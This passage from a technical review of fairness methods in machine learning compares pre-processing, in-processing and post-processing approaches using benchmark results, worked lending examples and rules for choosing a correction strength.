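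The researchers simulated a credit application 25 times, with 10,000 people in each run. The protected attribute affected the loan amount, the debt and the risk of not repaying in the "real" version of the data, but none of these in the "fair" version. They trained boosted trees on the real version with 11 strengths of a parity penalty, from none to one strong enough to bring the gap in average predictions between groups below one percentage point. As the penalty increased, AUC fell on test data from the real version but rose on test data from the fair version and on both kinds of pre-processed data.

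This sweep varied the strength of the penalty, an in-processing method, and kept the pre-processing at full strength. To measure the effect of pre-processing alone, the researchers also trained and tested penalty-free models on each version of the data. They repeated this with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, comparing Black and non-Hispanic White applicants.

| Data for training and testing | Parity gap, simulation | AUC, simulation | Parity gap, mortgages | AUC, mortgages |
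|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 17.5 points | 0.887 | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Fair world | 1.3 points | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| First method (fairadapt) | 1.8 points | 0.886 | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| Second method (warping) | 1.8 points | 0.893 | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

The simulation is the stronger evidence because the researchers could compare the pre-processed data with a fair world they had built. The mortgage data allow no such comparison. The recorded approval rates were 67.9% for White applicants and 48.6% for Black applicants. Pre-processing raised the rate for Black applicants to 67.7% or 67.9%, depending on the method, and the models were then tested against these altered approvals. The similar AUC values show that models can predict the altered approvals about as well as the recorded ones, but not that the altered approvals are right. The data also don't include whether borrowers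 repaid their loans.

Even on the recorded labels, parity reduced accuracy only slightly in the mortgage data. Only 5.2% of the applicants were Black, so the straight-line formula for a perfect model gives a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy for closing the 19.3-point gap, whether or not the labels were biased.

Leininger and colleagues treated every effect of race on approval as unjust, including effects through the applicant's debt ratio. They also had to assume which variables affect which, and they used only five besides race and approval. Someone who thinks a lender may legitimately consider debt would need a different fair world and would get a different measure of accuracy.

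### Two sets of labels for the same students

Real datasets seldom contain both a biased judgement and the outcome it was about. One exception, which Lenders and Calders published in 2023, contains the actual results of 856 school students and human volunteers' predictions of those results. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the human predictions and tested them against both sets of labels. They ran four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one post-processing method at a range of strengths, using five random splits of the data.

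The usual trade-off appeared when accuracy was measured against the human predictions, but accuracy measured against the actual results rose as the models became fairer. The methods with the better trade-off on the human predictions also did worse on the actual results, so a developer who chose a method from a curve based on biased labels could choose the wrong one.

This is the closest real-data counterpart to the invented example, and it includes pre-processing at several strengths. But it is a single dataset, and a small one: even if all 856 students were in the test set, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Defrance and colleagues note that the students' actual results probably contain some bias too, for example if schools supported some students better than others.

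### Property taxes and public services

US counties tax homes based on their assessed value, which can be checked against the later sale price. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, from about 95% of counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessment and sale price. For fairness, they asked whether owners of cheap homes paid tax on a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones. By one measure, assessments in 98% of counties were unfair in this way.

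The main cause is a lack of information. An assessor who knows little about a house will guess close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Better information moves the guesses closer to the homes' true values, so it can improve accuracy and fairness together.

Smith and colleagues tested this by building two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three characteristics of each property, such as floor area and year of construction, and the other added up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. A second experiment added neighbourhood data from the census to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Of the 238 with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures and nine showed a trade-off.

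These proportions leave out the counties without significant changes in both measures, which were the majority in each experiment and 85% of the total in the census experiment. Trade-offs were rare where the new data made a clear difference, but this doesn't show that nearly every county can improve both.

Even for property taxes, more accurate assessments aren't always fairer. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $600,000. Both assessments are 20% too high, so the tax is proportional to the homes' values. If the owner of the expensive home appeals and gets the assessment reduced to $500,000, the average error falls from 20% to 10%, but the cheap home is now taxed more relative to its value than the expensive one. In Cook County, Illinois, between 2021 and 2023, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom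 fifth.

The property tax study added data to models that were meant only to predict prices, with no strength parameter or parity constraint. Its definition of fairness is also easier to reconcile with accuracy. If every assessment equalled the sale price, the tax would be perfectly proportional, whereas a perfect lending model still has a parity gap when repayment rates differ between groups. Smith and colleagues warn that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best available data and models. Sale prices can also be biased, and they cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods undervalued by as much as 23% compared with similar homes elsewhere.

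Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, but they used post-processing, adjusting the models' scores after training. They studied programmes that could help only a limited number of people, in areas such as education and housing safety. Their results show that a fairness correction can sacrifice little accuracy in such settings, but not what effect a given strength of pre-processing would have. The loss may be small because a small programme has to choose among many borderline people with similar scores.

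### Three possible truths behind the same records

The argument from biased labels depends on facts missing from the records. In the invented example, the corrected model gains accuracy because the officials were wrong about the 20 disputed applicants. If those applicants were in fact unqualified, the four-point loss is real. If some were qualified, the correction raises accuracy only when more than half of the 16 additional people it approves are qualified. Someone without the true outcomes can't check this and has to assume something about how the bias arose.

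Wick and colleagues leave it to practitioners to decide whether the groups really are equal in the respect that matters, and say their conclusions don't apply where the groups are not. Real differences can exist for many reasons, including past discrimination. If one group has had less access to good schools, its members may truly be less likely to pass an exam, and a parity rule will then reduce accuracy even with perfect labels.

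The two views lead to different predictions about a sweep. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the records of A and B, which list 100 people as qualified in A and 80 in B. A correction then approves up to 20 more people in B, starting with any qualified applicants the officials mislabelled. The table shows its accuracy for three possible numbers of wrong labels.

| Share of the gap removed | Accuracy, recorded labels | True accuracy, 20 wrong labels | True accuracy, 10 wrong labels | True accuracy, no wrong labels |
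|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Half | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| All | 95% | 100% | 97.5% | 95% |

If label bias explains the whole gap, true accuracy keeps rising until the correction reaches full strength. If it explains none of the gap, true accuracy falls as the correction gets stronger. If it explains half, true accuracy peaks at a middle strength, beyond which the correction begins to approve unqualified people. Accuracy measured against the recorded labels follows the same curve in all three cases, so a more precise sweep on the same labels would not help to tell them apart.

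The lender could tell the three cases apart by carefully re-examining a random 60 of the 120 people in B whom the officials recorded as unqualified. It should find about ten mistakes in the first case, five in the second and none in the third.

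## Comparisons of many methods across datasets

A lender that has checked its labels still has to choose a method. Unlike a sweep of one method, comparing many methods on the same datasets and models helps show whether one would close the same gap with fewer mistakes than another, and whether the result would hold on different data.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that they often run each method at only one setting, usually the default in a software library. Suppose two teams test the partial correction of predicted scores for which Chzhen and Schreuder derived the exact trade-off curve. One team makes the full correction and reports no remaining gap in average scores and the full loss of accuracy. The other corrects halfway and reports half the gap and a quarter of the loss. In a table of results, the first would look like a fairer but less accurate method than the second, although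 both results lie on the same curve.

Most of the comparisons below use AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM. Its version of Feldman and colleagues' feature repair sets the repair level to 1, which is full strength, unless the user changes it. A comparison that keeps the default therefore doesn't test partial repair. With full repair, a classifier did no better than guessing on the German credit dataset.

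### A baseline made of constant answers

Separate charts of accuracy and fairness make it hard to tell whether a method has made a model fairer in a useful way or has simply made it worse. Max Hort and three colleagues proposed a test for this in 2021, called Fairea. It compares each method with a deliberately crude alternative:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure its accuracy and fairness on test data.
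2. Pick some of its predictions at random and replace them all with the same answer, such as "approve".
3. Measure accuracy and fairness again, and repeat with larger shares until every prediction is the same.
4. Join these points into a baseline and see where the method's result falls relative to it.

If p is the share of predictions replaced, then on average

remaining parity gap = (1 − p) × original gap

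accuracy = (1 − p) × original accuracy + p × accuracy of the constant answer.

The baseline is therefore a straight line. The lending model in the first worked example had an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 32 points, while approving everyone had an accuracy of 70%. Replacing half of the model's predictions with "approve" gives an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 16 points. This replacement requires no information about the applicants, so a method that reaches a 16-point gap is only useful if its accuracy is above 75%.

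Fairea sorts results into five regions, shown here with invented results for the same lending model.

| Region | Example result | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | 82% accuracy, 20-point gap | Fairer and more accurate |
| Good trade-off | 78% accuracy, 16-point gap | Fairer and less accurate, but above the baseline |
| Poor trade-off | 73% accuracy, 16-point gap | Fairer and less accurate, and below the baseline |
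| Inverted trade-off | 82% accuracy, 36-point gap | More accurate but less fair |
| Lose-lose | 77% accuracy, 36-point gap | Less accurate and less fair |

Massaging passes this test in Žliobaitė's experiment on Adult. Accuracy was 83.5% after massaging narrowed the gap, compared with about 79% if enough predictions had been replaced with "low income" to reach the same gap.

The choice of measure can change which region a result falls in. A constant answer always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so on that measure the lending model's baseline falls from 79% to 50% and passes through 64.5% at a gap of 16 points. At that gap, a method with an accuracy of 73% and a balanced accuracy of 70% would be a poor trade-off when judged by accuracy but a good one when judged by balanced accuracy.

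The effect on the selection ratio depends on which constant answer replaces the predictions. If it is "refuse", both groups' selection rates fall by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 0.60 until every prediction has been replaced. If it is "approve", replacing half of the predictions raises the rates to 90% and 74%, a ratio of 0.82. The model then meets the four-fifths rule even though half of its decisions don't depend on the applicant.

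### Seventeen methods and no overall winner

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness*, compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, some of which they used twice with different protected attributes. The 17 methods included 12 distinct algorithms, three of which the researchers counted several times, once for each fairness or error measure the algorithm could target. They trained three kinds of model and scored the results with 12 measures of performance and four of fairness.

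In the 2022 version of the study, performance fell significantly in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the performance measure. Fairness improved in only about half of cases (29% to 59%, depending on the fairness measure). In 37% of cases, the methods either made a poor trade-off or worsened both performance and fairness. The best method beat the others in only 29% of cases. That is well above the roughly 6% expected if all 17 methods were equally good, but someone who always chose that method would usually have missed a better one. A revised version of the study appeared in a journal in 2023.

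These results don't show how much of a method's failure is due to its settings rather than the method itself. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) investigated this for seven in-processing methods in *Different Horses for Different Courses*. An earlier benchmark, which ranked a method called HSIC first, had varied the strength of each method but kept the rest of the training set-up fixed. Ganesh and colleagues reused its code and also varied the learning rate, the neural network's design and the batch size, which is the number of records the network processes at a time.

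HSIC then lost its clear lead. On Adult, two other methods did as well or better in some set-ups. HSIC did less well on COMPAS and German credit, probably because it compares pairs of records within each batch, and the batches were small for these small datasets. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to train, while two that had looked mediocre did well. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods had similar trade-off curves on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit.

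Keeping the best of many runs also favours runs that did well by chance, especially on a dataset as small as German credit. The study covered only in-processing, so it is indirect evidence about methods that change the data.

If several methods offer the same trade-off, practitioners can choose between them on other grounds. Ganesh and colleagues measured how many people would get a different prediction from another model of similar accuracy. On Adult, the share was 17% with ordinary training, 28% with HSIC and 47% with adversarial debiasing. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess each person's group and penalises the first network when the guess is right. An applicant's result may therefore depend heavily on which training run the lender happened to keep.

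### Four pre-processing methods in three benchmarks

Three recent benchmarks include pre-processing methods, and their results conflict for several of these methods. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduced FairPrep, a testing framework with four pre-processing methods and five datasets. It is unrelated to a 2019 tool of the same name. The paper reports how pre-processing changed three of the datasets, but it reports a trained model's results only for reweighing on the Adult dataset.

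*Where to Intervene?* tests eight fairness methods, three of them pre-processing, on artificial records generated with privacy protection. The researchers used four datasets, three kinds of model and 12 levels of privacy, repeated each experiment 20 times, and measured all results on unaltered test records.

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven health datasets. It reports 69,696 configurations, but this counts every measure of the same model separately. There were 792 experiments, combining the 12 methods with six kinds of model and 11 pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute.

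| Method | Oldfield and colleagues, changes to the data | *Where to Intervene?*, trained models | Criscuolo and colleagues, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Selection ratio of 1.00 on all three datasets | Steadiest of the three pre-processing methods | Usually third of five for fairness |
| Learned fair representations | Almost all labels the same on two datasets | Smallest gaps, largest loss of accuracy | Highest accuracy, after manual tuning |
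| Feature repair | No change | Little effect | Last or joint last for fairness |
| Optimised pre-processing | Selection ratios of 0.82 to 0.93 | Not tested | Best for fairness on most datasets, often worst for accuracy |

**Learned fair representations** has the most contradictory results. The method replaces each record with a new description meant to help predict the outcome without revealing the person's group. When Oldfield and colleagues applied it to the German credit data, the transformed data labelled all 1,000 applicants good risks. That gives a selection ratio of 1, but a lender could get the same ratio by approving everyone.

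On COMPAS, the number of people with a favourable label fell from 2,795 to 161. The parity gap shrank from 13.5 points to 0.8, while the selection ratio stayed at 0.79. Fairea's crude baseline would produce almost exactly these numbers, because making 94% of the favourable labels unfavourable at random would also shrink the gap to 0.8 points and leave the ratio unchanged. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the method did anything useful on this dataset.

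The method also did badly at first in the health study. Criscuolo and colleagues then used a balanced sample of about 1,000 records, kept only the most relevant columns and repeatedly adjusted the method's most influential parameter. After these changes, it had the highest accuracy of all 12 methods. They ran most of the others at their default settings, so the ranking partly reflects the extra work and the different sample. Still, the improvement suggests that settings can matter as much for a pre-processing method as they did for the in-processing methods that Ganesh and colleagues tested.

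**Feature repair** looks weak in all three benchmarks, but for reasons that have little to do with repair itself. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that its rank-preserving changes are not enough to correct entrenched disparities. But their measures for this comparison mostly depend on the labels, which feature repair never changes, so it could have scored zero even if it had made the features identical in both groups.

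*Where to Intervene?* did test it with trained models, and the researchers blame the poor results on data preparation that didn't meet the method's assumptions. Two of their choices in preparing Adult may explain this. They removed education in years, capital gains and capital losses, three of the five numerical columns that del Barrio and colleagues had repaired. They also turned categories such as occupation into arbitrary numbers, whereas Feldman and colleagues had removed such columns.

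**Optimised pre-processing**, the method of Calmon and colleagues, randomly alters features and labels within a distortion limit. It satisfied more fairness measures than any other pre-processing method on most of the health datasets, but sometimes made predictions much worse. In data on heart attack patients, a model's accuracy at predicting who would die fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths it predicted fell from 96% to 36%.

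Only about 8% of these patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be right 92% of the time. Replacing 63% of the original model's predictions with "survives" would give an accuracy of 94.7% and predict 35% of the deaths, almost the same as the corrected model. It would also shrink the parity gap by 63%. Some of the loss may have occurred because Criscuolo and colleagues kept only the five columns most strongly correlated with the outcome when they ran this method. Dropping the other columns would reduce accuracy even at the weakest setting.

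**Reweighing** has the most consistent record. It gives the training data a perfect selection ratio by construction, so only the results from trained models are informative. Oldfield and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult and tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing reduced the parity gap across most of that range and left balanced accuracy about the same.

In the tests on private synthetic data, reweighing reduced the parity gap more than the gap in true positive rates. With one of the two data generators, it seemed to widen the true positive gap on Adult. Reweighing does not directly control which people the model gets wrong.

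Most of the differences between methods in the health study were not statistically significant. In one dataset, on diabetes patients in US hospitals, the uncorrected models already satisfied at least nine of the 11 fairness measures. Criscuolo and colleagues therefore advise first checking whether the original model needs a correction.

### Ordinary data preparation

Developers also change fairness without meaning to when they prepare data. Parziale, Voria and colleagues, in *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, ran 5,940 experiments on eight common practices:

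- duplicating records from the smaller outcome class, or dropping records from the larger one
- two ways of filling in missing values
- keeping only the most informative columns
- rescaling each column to a common range
- regularisation, which penalises complex models during training
- adding random variation to the inputs, which they call mutation testing

These practices had large effects. When they trained a logistic regression on Adult, for instance, its selection ratio for sex was 0.85 away from parity after they rescaled the columns and 0.56 away after they dropped records from the larger class. If a comparison of fairness methods prepares the data differently for each method, readers could easily mistake such an effect for an advantage of the method.

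Mutation testing most often improved fairness, but not for everyone. With a random forest on Adult, it left an average gap in error rates of 2 points between men and women, the lowest of any practice. The gap between racial groups was 14 points, about twice as large as with most of the others. Random noise also makes columns less informative, so a model may look fairer partly because it distinguishes less between applicants. Fairea's baseline could separate the two explanations, but the study used a different measure of cost:

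cost-effectiveness = (performance before − performance after) / (unfairness after − unfairness before).

On this measure, Parziale and colleagues found column selection and rescaling generally the most reliable, but the ratio is hard to interpret. Losing two points of accuracy to remove two points of unfairness gives −1, but so does gaining two points of accuracy while adding two points of unfairness. The ratio also becomes extreme when fairness barely changes. One result for duplicated records on Adult was −159, probably because the denominator was close to zero. The separate changes in accuracy and fairness would guide a developer better.

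### Is pre-processing worse than the alternatives?

Several comparisons suggest that adjusting a model's outputs works better than adjusting its training data. The researchers behind *Where to Intervene?* combined accuracy and fairness into one score, the distance from a perfect result:

score = √(½ × (1 − accuracy)² + ½ × gap²).

They also calculated it with the F1 score instead of accuracy, and used either the parity gap or the gap in true positive rates. In each of 11,088 matched comparisons, they took the best method from each stage. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%. Its average lead over pre-processing was 0.02. For a model with 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap, that lead is equivalent to raising accuracy to about 83% without changing the gap.

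Post-processing had an advantage in the main experiments because the researchers tuned it on real records, while the other methods used only synthetic ones. When they tuned it on synthetic records instead, they reached the same conclusion. They also tried 25 combinations of settings for each in-processing method, which made little difference. They ran the pre-processing methods only at their default settings, so the results show that post-processing usually beats untuned pre-processing on this kind of data. Testing a full range of pre-processing strengths might narrow the difference.

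The health study had a similar result for a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. The model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 71.4% with optimised pre-processing, but only to 82.7% with a post-processing method that aims for equalised odds. But the same post-processing method often crashed on datasets with very small groups, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 70 points, which looks more like a failed run than a trade-off.

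Cruz and Hardt (2024) make a more general case for post-processing in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier comparisons were often flawed because the methods used different underlying models and enforced fairness to different degrees. To correct for this, they "unprocess" each fair model by giving every group the cut-off that maximises accuracy. This shows how accurate the model would be without its fairness constraint, so they can compare it with post-processed models of similar quality. In their tests of thousands of models, post-processing an accurate model gave a trade-off at least as good as any other method they could evaluate.

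This fits the mathematics of borderline applicants, because post-processing can change the decisions closest to the cut-off first. Shifting the cut-offs also lets a lender move along the whole trade-off curve, whereas pre-processing requires training a new model at every strength. Post-processing is the better starting point if the lender controls its model and is allowed to use group membership in each decision.

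Many organisations don't meet the second condition. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Reweighing and massaging avoid separate cut-offs because they use group membership only during training. But an employer that applied feature repair to new applicants' test scores would have to rank them within their own group, and the Act also bars adjusting scores by race or sex.

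The other main reason to use pre-processing is that a publisher of data, such as a statistics office, doesn't control its users' models. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* addresses this case and argues that methods such as full repair remove more than they need to. If shoe size differs between men and women but doesn't help predict repayment, equalising it alters the data without making loan decisions fairer. A prediction made from a set of columns can't depend more strongly on group than the columns do, and it may depend on group much less.

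The proposed method therefore trains its own model and alters the data until that model's predictions depend less on group, while capping how much each column can change. The researchers tested three caps on each of three datasets, with five kinds of user model. They report more consistent trade-offs across these models than with competing pre-processing methods, including reweighing. But like feature repair, the method can alter a new person's record only if that person's group is known.

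They also prove that a user's model will become fairer if the publisher's model improves by a large enough margin. The margin has to cover, among other things, how poorly the two models fit the altered data and how much more unfair the publisher's model was to begin with. The proof requires predictions to change smoothly with the features, which may not hold for decision trees. Because the margin depends on the user's model, a publisher can't check the condition before release. It can only train several likely models on the altered data and measure the gap in each.

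## How a strength setting is chosen

A sweep gives a developer several models but doesn't determine which one to use. The following invented results are for a lender that repaired its training data at five strengths and tested a model at each.

| λ | Accuracy | Selection ratio | Accuracy + ratio | Distance from the ideal, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 84.8% | 0.62 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
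| 0.5 | 84.2% | 0.74 | 1.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 0.86 | 1.69 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 81.0% | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.00 |

All five settings are on the Pareto frontier, because every increase in strength improves fairness and reduces accuracy. The lender could defend λ = 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how it chooses.

### Selection rules and what they value

A lender with a fairness floor chooses the most accurate setting that meets it. With a floor of 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, the lender chooses λ = 0.75. It rejects a ratio of 0.79 however accurate the model is, and treats ratios above 0.80 as no better than 0.80. A finer sweep could find a more accurate setting that still meets the floor. If results change evenly between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the setting halfway between them would have a ratio of 0.80 and an accuracy of 83.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points higher than at λ = 0.75.

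The lender could instead limit how much accuracy it is willing to lose and choose the fairest setting within that limit. A limit of one percentage point leads to λ = 0.5, and a limit of two points leads to λ = 0.75. This rule puts the lender's interests first and leaves the disadvantaged group with whatever gap remains. The limit should also reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. Losing one point of accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants, but a default usually costs a lender more than turning away a good customer, so two equally accurate models can differ in profit.

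Choosing the λ with the highest sum of accuracy and the selection ratio gives λ = 1. The sum implicitly treats one percentage point of accuracy as worth 0.01 of the ratio, and even the last step to full repair gains 0.14 of the ratio for a loss of two points of accuracy. If the lender writes accuracy as 85 instead of 0.85, the same method gives λ = 0. It is better to decide explicitly how much accuracy to give up for a higher ratio. In this sweep, λ = 0.5 is best for a lender willing to lose between 0.05 and 0.10 percentage points of accuracy for each 0.01 gained in the ratio, λ = 0.75 is best between 0.10 and 0.14 points, and λ = 1 is best above that.

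Adding several measures together can cause less visible problems. In *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs*, Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues (2024) plan an automated search that weights performance and unfairness equally. The search tries to minimise an unfairness score, which is the sum of the parity gap, the gap in true positive rates and the selection ratio. But a fair model has a selection ratio of 1, not 0. As the score is defined, a model that treats both groups identically gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. A model that selects 10% of one group and nobody from the other, with true positive rates of 30% and 0%, gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4 and looks fairer. Using the ratio's distance from 1 would fix this, and their worked example suggests that they intend something similar.

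Some developers rescale each measure so that the worst result in the sweep becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, then choose the setting nearest the ideal point, which is 1 on both. Here that is λ = 0.5, narrowly ahead of λ = 0.75. Rescaling puts both measures on the same scale, but it gives the four-point range in accuracy the same weight as the range in the ratio from 0.50 to 1.00. The choice can therefore depend on models that nobody would use. For example, if the lender adds a bad model with an accuracy of 75% and a ratio of 0.70, the nearest setting becomes λ = 0.75.

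Others choose the setting at the bend in the curve, after which each gain in fairness lowers accuracy much more. One way to find the bend is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the rescaled curve and take the point farthest from it, which is again λ = 0.5. But this curve has no sharp bend. Each additional 0.01 of the ratio lowers accuracy by 0.02 points in the first step, then by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14. The bend also doesn't show whether the level of fairness reached is acceptable. At λ = 0.5, the disadvantaged group's selection rate is still only 74% of the other group's.

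Finally, the developer can present the whole frontier and let somebody else choose the setting. *Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks* (González Zelaya, 2022) gives the example of a company that hires in three countries. The first requires equal hiring of men and women, the second allows a difference of up to 10%, and the third has no rule. The company can pick a different point on the same frontier for each country and see how much accuracy it loses by complying with each law. The developer still makes some of the value judgements by choosing which measures go on the axes.

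González Zelaya also describes how to choose a setting based on a belief about the data, without sweeping over values. A resampling method called PARDS copies or drops records to change each group's rate of positive labels. Its parameter d runs from 1 (no change) through 0 (equal rates in the training data) to −1 (the groups swap rates). Someone who trusts the recorded outcomes would choose 1, someone who believes the groups are really equal would choose 0, and someone who favours affirmative action would choose −1. This makes the value judgement explicit, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model's decisions will match the belief.

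### How much of the sweep is noise

With 500 test records, the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is about 1.6 points. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to distinguish from chance. Even the four-point drop between no repair and full repair would be less than two standard errors of the difference if the lender tested the two models on separate sets of 500 people.

Testing both models on the same people is more precise, because only the people they disagree about affect the difference in accuracy. Raising λ from 0 to 0.75 loses the lender a net ten correct decisions. If the two models disagree about 50 people and the original model is right about 30 of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the two-point loss could easily be chance. If they disagree about only ten people and the original model is right about all ten, the standard error is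 0.6 points and the loss is probably real.

The selection ratio is even noisier. Suppose the test set has 250 people from each group, and the model at λ = 0.75 approves 100 from A and 86 from B. The ratio is 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 1.08. If the model at λ = 1 (full repair) approves 100 from each group, the ratio is 1 and the interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.24. A lender that wants the whole interval above 0.8 would have to choose full repair or test more people.

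### Searching for a setting

The simplest method is a grid search, which tries every value on a list. It works well for one parameter but requires much more computation when the lender also tunes the model. Five strengths, ten tree depths and three learning rates make 150 combinations, and repeating each five times means training 750 models.

Joint tuning is still worthwhile because the model settings that suit the original data may not suit repaired data. In the invented sweep, suppose shallower trees would raise accuracy at λ = 1 from 81.0% to 82.5%. A lender with a budget of 2.5 points would then choose full repair instead of λ = 0.75. Ganesh and colleagues found that such settings could change the ranking of in-processing methods. Similarly, a sweep that keeps the model settings fixed can make strong pre-processing look worse than it is.

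Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials than a grid search. It fits a curve to the results so far and estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point, then runs the next trial where the curve looks promising or where uncertainty is high. González Zelaya used it to find d for PARDS, training models on 90% of the training data and measuring their selection ratios on the other 10%.

For a logistic regression on Adult with copied records, the best d was −0.61, well past d = 0, where women and men have equal rates of positive labels in the training data. At −0.61, the women's rate in the training data is about 12 points higher than the men's, and the model predicts positive labels at equal rates for both.

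The search considered only how far the selection ratio was from 1 and set no limit on how much accuracy could fall. On test data, the ratio rose from 0.30 to about 1, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.1%. The share of high earners the model identified fell much further, from 59% to 42.5%. A lender that cared about finding good applicants might have stopped earlier, but the search objective didn't include this share.

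Evolutionary search suits problems with many separate choices. González Zelaya's tool FairPipes uses it to search 3,240 combinations of ordinary data-preparation choices, such as how to fill in missing values. It starts with ten random combinations and ranks them by a weighted sum of error and the parity gap. It then keeps the best one, mixes parts of the others and makes a few random changes. After 20 rounds it has tried about 6% of the combinations.

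On four datasets, FairPipes came 34% to 55% closer to the best possible score than trying 210 combinations at random. It estimated the whole frontier significantly better on only one of the four. A developer who wants to show a decision maker the full range of options may therefore do about as well with random search, which is much simpler.

*Trusting Fair Data* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) uses evolutionary search to choose which training records to delete. Strength here means the share of records removed. The search tries to reduce both this share and the largest gap in positive rates between any two groups. It also penalizes removing a group entirely, because deleting everyone in a disadvantaged group could otherwise count as perfect fairness.

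To pick one dataset from the resulting frontier, Duong and Conrad minimised

gap / β + share of records removed.

The experiments used two values of β: about 1, which is the largest gap possible, and the gap in the original data, which was 17 points on Adult. With β near 1, closing Adult's whole gap is worth deleting at most 17% of the records. With β set to the original gap, it is worth deleting all of them. The first setting kept 99% of Adult and left the gap at 17 points after rounding, while the second kept 54% and reduced the gap to 8 points. Both values seem reasonable, and choosing the second doesn't look like a decision to delete almost half the data.

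The results also show that a search can miss the true frontier. A simpler search that minimised the weighted sum directly also kept 54% of Adult, but its gap was 5 points, so the dataset with the 8-point gap was not on the true frontier. When Duong and Conrad started the search from subsets of varied sizes instead of subsets with about half the records, their measure of frontier quality on Adult rose from about 0.5 to at least 0.84, out of a maximum of 1.

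Duong and Conrad trained four kinds of model on the reduced datasets and tested them on unaltered records. These models were rarely fairer than those trained on all the data. They conclude that fairness is certain to improve only in the training set.

### Separate data for choosing and for testing

Choosing a setting by its results on the test set overstates its performance. Suppose five settings all have a true accuracy of 84%, and the lender measures each on 500 test records. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the five results would average 85.9%, and the highest of 20 would average 87.1%. Using the same test records for every setting makes the errors partly correlated, which reduces the overstatement but rarely removes it.

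Fairness floors have the same problem. Suppose the floor is 0.8, and five models each have a true selection ratio of 0.75 and approve 40% of group A. If each is tested on 250 people from each group, it has about a 30% chance of scoring 0.8 or more. With independent sampling errors, the chance that at least one model passes is 83%. A lender that deploys a model that passed will probably see a ratio below 0.8 on new applicants.

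The developer usually divides the records into three parts, trains every candidate model on the first, chooses the strength on the second, and uses the third only once, to measure the chosen model's accuracy and fairness. Anything the pre-processing method estimates from the data, such as the ranks for a repair or the weights for reweighing, should come from the first part only.

Choosing a strength is difficult with a small dataset. If a developer keeps 200 of the 1,000 German credit records for the final test, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. The developer holds out one fold for testing, chooses the strength by cross-validation within the remaining folds, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. The chosen λ may differ from fold to fold, which is a sign that the data can't determine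 it precisely.

FairPipes doesn't keep these steps apart. It ranks combinations by their scores on test folds and reports results from the same kind of score. The algorithm in the thesis also prepares the whole dataset before dividing it into folds. If a preparation step copies records to balance the classes, copies of the same person can end up in both the training and the test data, and a model can score well by memorizing them. The comparison with random search is still informative because both searches had the same advantage, but the accuracy figures may be too high.

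### Estimating the best attainable frontier

A sweep shows the results of one method, but a decision maker may want to know whether better results were possible. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimates the smallest gap that any model of a given type could have at each level of accuracy, with a confidence interval. The paper's models use a fairness penalty during training, not pre-processing, but the estimate can also be used to judge models of the same type trained on repaired data.

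Normally, each strength of the penalty requires its own neural network. Taufiq and colleagues train a single network on many strengths, with the strength as an extra input. The developer can then trace the whole curve of accuracy against fairness by changing that input. Training the single network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

The intervals come from calibration records that the network never saw in training. One of the formulas they use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error for an accuracy measured on n records:

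margin = √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 500 records and α = 5%, the margin is 6.1 points, which is larger than the entire range of accuracy in the invented sweep. Getting it down to one point would take about 18,400 records. Taufiq and colleagues also use other methods, some of which give narrower intervals but rely on approximations that are only exact for large samples.

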